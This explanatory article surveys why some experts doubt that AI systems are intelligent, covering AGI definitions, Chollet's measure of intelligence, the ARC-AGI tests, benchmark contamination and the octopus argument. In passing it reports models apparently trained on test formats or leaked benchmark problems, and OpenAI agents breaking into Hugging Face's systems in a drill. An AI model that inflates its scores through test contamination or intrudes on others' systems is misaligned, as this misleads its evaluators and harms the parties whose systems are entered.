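# Why some AI experts doubt that machines are intelligent, and how their forecasts have fared

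## What do experts deny when they say a machine is not intelligent?

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and neighbouring fields hold that current AI systems are not intelligent, or that they fall far short of the general intelligence of people. This scepticism is as old as the field, but its main target today is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the sceptics did the work that made such programs possible. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for neural networks now common in computer vision, told an audience in April 2026 that today's systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Others in the industry disagree. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer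 scientist Judea Pearl* reports that Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip maker Nvidia, have both claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is already here.

The question "is it intelligent?" runs together at least four claims:

- Current systems have some intelligence or understanding.
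- Current systems have general intelligence.
- Present methods, carried further, will lead to general intelligence.
- General intelligence will arrive by a stated date.

Some of these answers depend on each other. Anyone who sees no intelligence at all in current systems can hardly grant them general intelligence, and if general intelligence already exists, nobody needs to argue about the method or the date. Otherwise a researcher can combine the answers freely, and most of the well-known sceptics do.

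### Language models, benchmarks and forecasts

An LLM is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units connected in layers. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. To set the weights, developers feed the network text from across the internet and have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, this stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

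The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of the work they want, rewarding outputs that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a program can check. They also train it to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. Finally, they connect the model to ordinary software that lets it search the web, run code and keep notes. A model that uses such tools to work towards a goal with little supervision is called an agent.

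These later stages matter to the dispute because many sceptical descriptions fit only the first stage. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) adopts a definition of a language model as a network that has learned only to predict strings of text, which he calls, to a first approximation, "super-autocomplete". That description fits a base model well, but it fits less well when a system has also learned from rewards for correct answers and can run the programs it writes. Rapaport calls the difference between a model and the system around it important, but mostly sets it aside for convenience.

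A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Leading models score very highly on many benchmarks, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which the results often overstate how useful a system is in real work. This happens partly because some models were trained on the test questions.

A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, with a date or probability attached. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). LeCun made a looser forecast at Brown, saying that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. Anyone could check Hassabis's forecast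 in 2029 if people agreed by then on what AGI is. LeCun's would clearly fail only if human-level intelligence arrived within the five years, because "a good path" is a matter of opinion.

### The strongest systems at the end of 2026

The systems in dispute now do far more than chat. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he said he had completed with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports applause from many scientists, but the announcement alone does not establish the proof. A month earlier Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that advanced agents can finish in weeks some tasks that might have taken highly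 experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that mathematicians may be "poring over" 722 new machine-produced manuscripts for a while. OpenAI's agents also broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this a drill, since a person launched it and OpenAI's ordinary guardrails were not in place. Large gaps remain. LeCun answered the Riemann announcement by noting that no car yet drives itself under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old does untaught. But AI's abilities are changing quickly. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed independent multi-day projects and mathematics that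 needs novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. If the reports of Karpathy and Alpoge hold up, both items were out of date within a year. Household work by robots was on the same list, and LeCun's complaint suggests that it still belongs there.

### Denying one claim and accepting another

Rapaport doubts that today's systems are intelligent at all. He thinks AI in its original sense, the attempt to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, has "not yet succeeded", because current systems lack important features of intelligence and people cannot trust their answers. Yet he sees no scientific reason why AI should fail in the end. Researchers have already shown that many aspects of cognition are computable, and nobody has produced a generally accepted argument that some essential aspect is not. This claim is only about what machines could do in principle,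 and it doesn't support LLMs as the route or predict a date. The computer scientist Judea Pearl was harsher about present systems, crediting deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". TechRadar reprinted the line in November 2026, but it comes from a 2018 book, published before any of the systems now in dispute existed.

Unlike Rapaport, Karpathy accepts that a network can be intelligent. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training fills a network with knowledge and also makes it intelligent, because the patterns in the text give rise to small problem-solving routines inside it. He was sceptical about how soon AGI would arrive. Agents "just don't work", he said. They could not remember what a user told them from one job to the next, they handled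 computers badly, and they lacked the intelligence to replace an employee or an intern. He called these problems tractable and expected most of the progress to come, as before, from better data, hardware and algorithms, though he also thought the field would go through further upheavals. Asked why he predicted ten years and not one or fifty, he cited some 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail, and a feeling that the difficulties averaged out at about a decade.

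Part of this changed within weeks. By December 2025 Karpathy had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to leaving about 80% to agents. In The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he says the agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In March he told an interviewer that he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's article includes no new date for AGI. One of his premises had failed, but his conclusion might still hold, because Hassabis, in an April 2026 interview, still counted learning from new experience among the unsolved problems.

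LeCun objects to the current method, not to the idea of machine intelligence. Asked whether present models will lead to human-level intelligence, he told Annelies Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, "Absolutely no." He grants that they are useful and work well in programming and mathematics, where he says much of reasoning consists of handling symbols. But he says they lack a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. He calls the LLM industry's central bet "complete BS", but he thinks machines with world models can reach human-level intelligence, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build them. He therefore has a commercial interest in the claim, and Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

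Marcus denies that general intelligence is here. His evidence includes employers who attribute staff cuts to AI and later quietly hire people again. For more than twenty years he has argued that neural networks alone are not enough, and in 2022 he called for hybrids of networks and explicit symbolic rules. He now says, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), that companies have been building such hybrids since late 2023 by wrapping their models in conventional programs, and that nobody wants to admit it. For example, the code around Anthropic's programming agent, which the company accidentally published in March 2026, ran to more than 500,000 lines. University researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

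This makes "present methods" ambiguous. The phrase could mean only making the network larger, which Marcus rejects and hardly anyone still does, or it could include the program around the network, an approach he can claim to have recommended. Counting lines of code does not settle which part does the thinking, however. As Infobae's columnist notes, the model supplies the expertise, while the surrounding program handles permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still defends the hypothesis that computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever new methods.

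Hassabis agrees with Marcus that today's systems are not general, because they do not keep learning after training, lose track of information over long tasks, and make elementary reasoning errors even though they can do difficult mathematics. He nonetheless expects AGI by 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying it was five to ten years away.

### Three definitions of AGI

Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from differing definitions of the term. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says it refers to systems with the flexibility of a human mind across many domains, rather than systems that excel at a single game. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".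 Karpathy still prefers a stricter definition he recalls from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. NDTV uses the looser definition common in the press, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to people's.

The table applies three of these to an imaginary but realistic leading system of late 2026, which has every digital tool but no body.

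| Definition | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to people's (NDTV) | Arguably yes, on its record in mathematics, programming and languages |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter, in Scientific American) | No, if physical work counts; disputed if it does not |
| Any economically valuable task, at human level or better (Karpathy) | No; a single task such as lifting a box is enough to fail it |

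The middle row depends on how much of the economy is digital work. Karpathy guessed, in his conversation with Patel, that purely digital knowledge work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy. If he is roughly right, a machine that did all of this work flawlessly would still do none of the work in at least four-fifths of the economy, so it could not outperform people at "most" valuable work. People who say that machines will soon meet the charter's standard usually exclude physical labour first, which Karpathy calls "a pretty major concession".

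LeCun would reject the whole table. He judges intelligence by the ability to solve new problems without having trained for them, and he prefers the term "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". By that standard, a long list of accomplishments proves little if the machine was trained for each one. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would challenge his view, since no training text contained one, though he could answer that mathematics is one of the two fields he had already conceded.

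The choice of definition also has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps the right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, which a panel of experts must then verify.

### Who counts as an expert

Such a panel would need several kinds of people. Developers at AI companies see systems before release and know how they were built. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies develop and test the most advanced models, especially those used only internally. Academic researchers usually lack that view, but they can publish unwelcome results about a company's product without asking it first, and many of them know older approaches to AI that the developers never needed. Cognitive scientists study understanding, memory and reasoning in people and animals, so they can tell when a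 machine's success only superficially resembles a human ability, though they may never have trained a large model. Forecasters, including "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects, may know a good deal about how often confident predictions come true, even if they know little about neural networks.

Many people belong to more than one group. LeCun is a professor and runs a company, and Rapaport works across computer science, philosophy, linguistics and cognitive science. Expertise on one of the four claims also carries over poorly to the others. An engineer who knows what next month's model can do has no special knowledge of whether it understands anything, and a philosopher with a theory of understanding has no special knowledge of what machines will be able to do in 2029.

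People also disagree because they have access to different systems. In October 2026 Karpathy estimated that about 6 billion people had barely used an LLM, that one to two billion used free tools, and that around 20 million used the best available models professionally in programming and mathematics. He thought only about 5,000 had access to the agents that do years of work in weeks. His figures are rough, but they would explain how two competent people can sincerely describe "current AI" and have different machines in mind. Even close familiarity goes out of date. Karpathy was using agents every day when he told Patel that they did not work.

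## Does passing hard tests show intelligence?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, had already put into mathematical form a standard much like LeCun's, the ability to handle new problems. He thought AI researchers were measuring skill rather than intelligence when they compared machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess or video games. Developers can "buy" skill, as he put it, by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving it unlimited practice.

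Chollet's example is a lookup table. A developer could store a huge number of situations from a video game, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, the program would find the most similar one in the table and make the stored move. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would be useless at everything else. Chollet believed that the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, a program that played the battle game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

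### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. His formal measure has five main components:

- Scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system, with more weight on the tasks we value more.
- Skill is the system's average score on new situations from a task, once training is over.
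- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest answer to the training examples supplies.

For each task, Chollet multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides the result by the sum of priors and experience. He weights each possible course of training by its probability, so a system that succeeds only with lucky training examples scores lower. He then averages over all the tasks in the scope.

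He measures information by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. If the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long and the system's starting knowledge supplies 20 bits of it, the system's priors are 0.2.

An invented case illustrates the measure. Two systems learn a hidden rule for recolouring patterns, and each then recolours 95 of 100 new patterns correctly. The rule takes 100 bits to write down, and both systems start with 20 of them. System A trains on a million examples, which cover nearly every kind of pattern and supply 75 more bits, leaving it only 5 to work out for itself. System B trains on three examples, which supply 30 bits, leaving it 50 to work out.

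| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Score on new patterns | 95% | 95% |
| Priors | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Experience | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | about 0.05 | 1.00 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank the two systems equal, but on Chollet's measure System B scores about 19 times as high. Examples count as experience only if the system learns something from them. If System A had absorbed everything useful from its first thousand examples, the rest would not count. But when a slow learner needs to see the same point repeatedly, every repetition counts against it.

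Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, so it serves mainly as a guide to designing tests. Oddly, it also counts knowledge against a system. A machine that already contained the solution to every task would score close to zero, however useful it was. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and that he offers his because it is useful. The sceptics' argument about tests requires only the point that nobody can tell System A from System B by score alone, not his full definition.

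### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet built a test on this idea, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The tasks need no language or schooling, only the sort of knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help.

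Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that language models' scores on his ARC-AGI test rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice tasks, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. He wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI's capabilities.

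ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People need about five minutes for a task, up from about 30 seconds on the first version. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%. By the end of the year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. A system from the company Poetiq, which made Google's Gemini 3 Pro rework its answers repeatedly, had reached 54% at $30 a task. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

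The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that these gains came entirely from better reasoning. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve similar tasks, check the answers automatically, and then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, little in the real test would be new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both grid tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers. In its written reasoning, the model matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as the ARC colour code does, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This shows that the model knew the format, though not that it had seen the secret test questions. Even so, a model that has practised heavily on the format is closer to System A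 than its score suggests.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games, of which the foundation keeps 110 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out the controls and the aim by experiment. Later levels are harder and count more toward the score.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful first-time human player needed by the number the machine needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the machine took 100, the machine earns 1% for that level, not 10%. In practice the testers stop a machine after about five times the human number, so a finished level earns at least about 4%. The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall, so it must have left most levels unfinished.

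The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of about ten members of the public finished each game completely.

Scores rose quickly. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about three months after its predecessor scored 0.43%. He called the result scandalously bad by human standards and scandalously good by those of other models. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

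### Why one model had two scores

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. With the "Provider Adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

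| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning helps a great deal when the model has to rebuild its understanding from notes, but hardly at all when it can keep its earlier thinking. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to none. She also corrects a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared on her own site. Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high.

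Her headline overstates the harness's role. A model with better memory still has to use what it remembers to win a game, and separating the two effects would require running older models with the same adapter. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare a model with people, because human players do not lose their train of thought after every move.

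The foundation's main worry, however, was that a harness full of strategies for particular games measures the intelligence of the people who wrote it. Its staff report in *ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game by itself, and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% either way. The same concern underlies Chollet's argument, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that a true AGI should not need human guidance tailored to the task. But this objection barely applies to the adapter, which the foundation says only manages memory.

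ARC Prize assesses Astra favourably but does not claim that it is AGI. On 96% of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person tested. It also wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact shorthand and used them to plan. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, the foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as a limited test in closed environments and says that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

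Marcus agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result impressive and says it vindicates his long campaign for systems that build explicit, symbolic models of the world. But he thinks the main question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 also differs from Chollet's own definition of intelligence, because it counts a machine's actions in the game but not what the machine learned beforehand. A developer who trained a model on millions of similar games could raise its score without making it better at learning new things. The foundation tries to prevent this by keeping most of its games secret and making them unlike the public ones, but it cannot measure a company's training. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, which makes it hard to rule out such training.

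Results from smaller models are a reason to take the possibility seriously. In November 2026 ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, so what it had learned about the puzzles hardly helped it with the games. By then the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97% on the games, so ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate them. A test in another unfamiliar format would show whether their skill carries over any better.

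### Leaked questions and faulty marking

Other benchmarks are easier to contaminate than ARC because their questions and answers often appear online and end up in the training text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because it had been trained on the older problems.

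Even when the test questions are kept secret, a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions, but not benign ones, in its training pictures. Testing it on new pictures from the same clinics would not have exposed the mistake.

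Benchmarks can also mark correct answers wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, models must fix 500 real bugs in published software, and automated tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the set. The auditors found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

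The audit implies that a correct solution could be marked wrong on at least 82 problems, about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that remembered the official repair might pass them anyway, so near the top of the scale a higher score could reflect better memory rather than better programming. But the audit does not only support the sceptics, because the faulty tests also made some models look less capable than they were. Anyone who cited those unsolved problems as evidence of the technology's limits was relying partly on marking errors.

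### Mitchell's case from uneven ability

Mitchell's main argument applies even to a test with no leaks or errors. In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, and exams rely on this. Someone who passes the bar exam can probably do much of a junior lawyer's work. She argues that this connection does not hold for machines. In a public conversation with Mitchell, published as *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that courts had punished many lawyers for submitting briefs with citations invented by chatbots.

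This unevenness is popularly called "jagged intelligence". One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. Mitchell concludes that if these systems have internal models of the world at all, those models are not like ours. She attributes this partly to how LLMs learn.

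Particular failures tend not to last. In the conversation with Narayanan, Mitchell gave the example of a chatbot that could not draw a room without an elephant in it. Narayanan pointed out that Google and OpenAI had just released systems that seemed not to have the problem. "I have to update my talk every three days now," she replied. The models the Apple researchers tested are also older than the systems now in dispute. But none of this contradicts Mitchell's claim, which is that when companies fix one strange failure, users find another, often where nobody would have looked for it.

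In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept the pattern but deny that it counts against general intelligence. They define a generally intelligent system as one that can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. People do badly at many of them. We cannot sense electric fields in water, calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or communicate by echolocation, but it would be unfair to call us stupid for that.

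Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", better than people at some things, worse at others, and liable to mistakes that few people would make. Even an outstanding system would sometimes fail at something that looks obvious to us, so such failures do not by themselves show that it lacks general intelligence. Their argument also counts against enthusiasts, because if an AI's abilities do not go together the way a person's do, we cannot infer its other abilities from an excellent result on an IQ test. Mitchell makes the same point about the bar exam.

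The remaining disagreement is about the kind of mistakes systems make. A system whose mistakes are scattered across familiar and unfamiliar tasks alike may well have a broad but uneven ability. But if its mistakes become more common the further a task is from its training, the system is bad at generalising, and calling it strange does not answer the objection. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

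The ARC Prize Foundation took a similar view in *ARC-AGI-3*. It argued that "jagged" is imprecise because the pattern has an explanation. Models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and where a program can check their answers. Human reasoning, it wrote, is not tied to knowledge in this way. That probably exaggerates the contrast, since people also reason better about subjects they know. Astra's results five months later weakened the argument further, because the model did well in games designed to be new to it. But a game shows clearly when a player has completed a level, so success there is weak evidence about work whose answers are hard to check.

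### When does a better test become a moved goalpost?

Enthusiasts have heard objections like these before. When a machine does something thought to require intelligence, critics reply that it didn't require intelligence after all, a pattern the writer Pamela McCorduck called the "AI effect". According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that people downgrade a task to a mechanical one when a machine masters it, in order to keep humanity special. Chess lost much of its prestige as a test of thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 by convincing judges in written conversation that it was human, but the news attracted little attention.

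Even if Hofstadter is right about the motive, the critics may still have been right about chess. Chollet defends them by pointing to what we learned from Deep Blue. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a program would need the whole range of human reasoning to play chess well, but Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Playing chess well is still some evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing how to play and a strong player must have used a general ability to learn. Deep Blue did not learn the game that way, so we cannot draw the same conclusion from its victories.

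The trouble with this defence is that people could use it for ever. After any achievement a sceptic could say that the machine must have found another shortcut. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, finds the same habit in the study of animals. When researchers showed that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, sceptics attributed the behaviour first to instinct, then to conditioning and then to a narrow adaptation. It took decades for most scientists to accept that crows reason about causes. Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, thinks sceptics should say what evidence would change their minds, and he sets three conditions for the answer:

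- It must describe a test that someone could really carry out.
- The same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
- The sceptic must state it before the evidence arrives, and must promise to accept the verdict.

He allows that a single change of test can be reasonable. To judge such a change, it also helps to ask whether the critic has a reason for it apart from the machine's success, such as evidence that the questions leaked, and whether the critic ever accepted the old test. Chollet had already called the Turing test a "red herring" in 2019, so he did not move the goalposts when GPT-4.5 passed it six years later. Someone who had defended the test until 2025 and then dropped it without a new reason would have moved them. Treating "the critics" as one group hides this difference, because the people who set a test are often not the people who reject it.

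ARC does well on most of these questions. Anyone with access to the games can run the test, and real people have taken it. If anything, the human baseline is a little high, because it is roughly the median player among only those who finished a level. The foundation also had a reason to replace the grid puzzles, since it had found signs that models had been trained on them. It previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when the best models were still far from solving ARC-AGI-2, so it was not replacing a test that models had already beaten.

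The condition that the standard be stated beforehand is harder for ARC to meet, though ARC does meet it as a measure of progress. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months was real progress, even without the adapter. A sceptic who relied on the low scores in March should now acknowledge that progress.

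ARC does not work as a test of whether AGI has arrived. The foundation has a stable definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but it has never named a score that would show that a machine meets the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the remaining gap as "definitionally a moving target", and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, presented the games as a way to prove that AI systems are not yet as smart as people.

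Looking for what machines still do badly is a sensible way to direct research. But scores on the newest test will always start low, because its designers chose tasks that machines do badly. A low score on a new version therefore shows that machines have a weakness, and is only weak evidence of how able they are overall. On this approach, AGI would have arrived when the foundation could no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, but nobody has said how long it should search before giving up. The foundation could largely meet Gilestro's third condition by announcing, before it tests any model on its next format, what score in the first tests would change its mind.

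## Does the way language models work rule out intelligence?

Some sceptics think the way language models work rules out intelligence, so they see no need to wait for better tests. The boldest argue that a machine trained on text can never understand its own words, whatever it achieves. Others argue only that such a machine will make mistakes in long answers, on hard puzzles or on unfamiliar problems, and events can prove those predictions false.

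### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, the person follows the rules and passes back fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that rules for arranging symbols (syntax) are not enough for meaning (semantics). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write.

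The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually cuts in and impersonates B. A doesn't notice during small talk. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language, however large it becomes, cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between words and something outside language.

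One claim in the story is that the octopus will fail when someone needs a useful answer to an unusual request. This has not held up well as a description of language models. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, though they were trained on vastly more text than the letters of two castaways. The story also contains a claim about meaning, which no chatbot's answer could disprove, because Bender and Koller would say that even a perfect answer came from patterns in text.

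Bender and other colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that the models combine words by probability without reference to what the words mean. Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed judging machines by their conversation, had raised a similar worry about students in 1950. Rapaport points out that Turing compared one version of his test to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

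Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, gave five models a test of roughly this kind. They described invented languages in plain English, with no examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. They ran each model 50 times on each rule. In all three families of tasks, the models' answers shifted in the direction the instructions required, and some translations matched a complicated answer key exactly. Word patterns alone could not easily produce that result. But the models varied widely, and the one not trained as an assistant shifted less than the others. Zimmerman and colleagues present their preliminary results as proof that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction, but do not claim that models understand as people do.

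Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a small language model that they had trained on millions of records of the board game Othello. Each record was a list of moves such as "E6, B3", with nothing about the rules or the board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) puts the model's best success rate at choosing legal moves at 99.99%. To test whether the model had only memorised sequences, Li and colleagues retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and it still chose legal moves almost every time. They found patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to the state of each square. When they changed those patterns, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. This last result matters most because it shows that the model was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves. Still, Othello has only 64 squares and a few fixed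 rules, so a network can reconstruct it far more easily than the world that ordinary text describes.

There is also some evidence that text preserves a good deal of the structure of the visible world. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related meanings get similar lists. Vision models do the same with pictures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies this to the octopus, reporting that researchers can map word embeddings onto visual ones accurately enough to find the right visual concept from text alone. But the octopus has only the text, so someone with access to pictures has to supply the visual embeddings.

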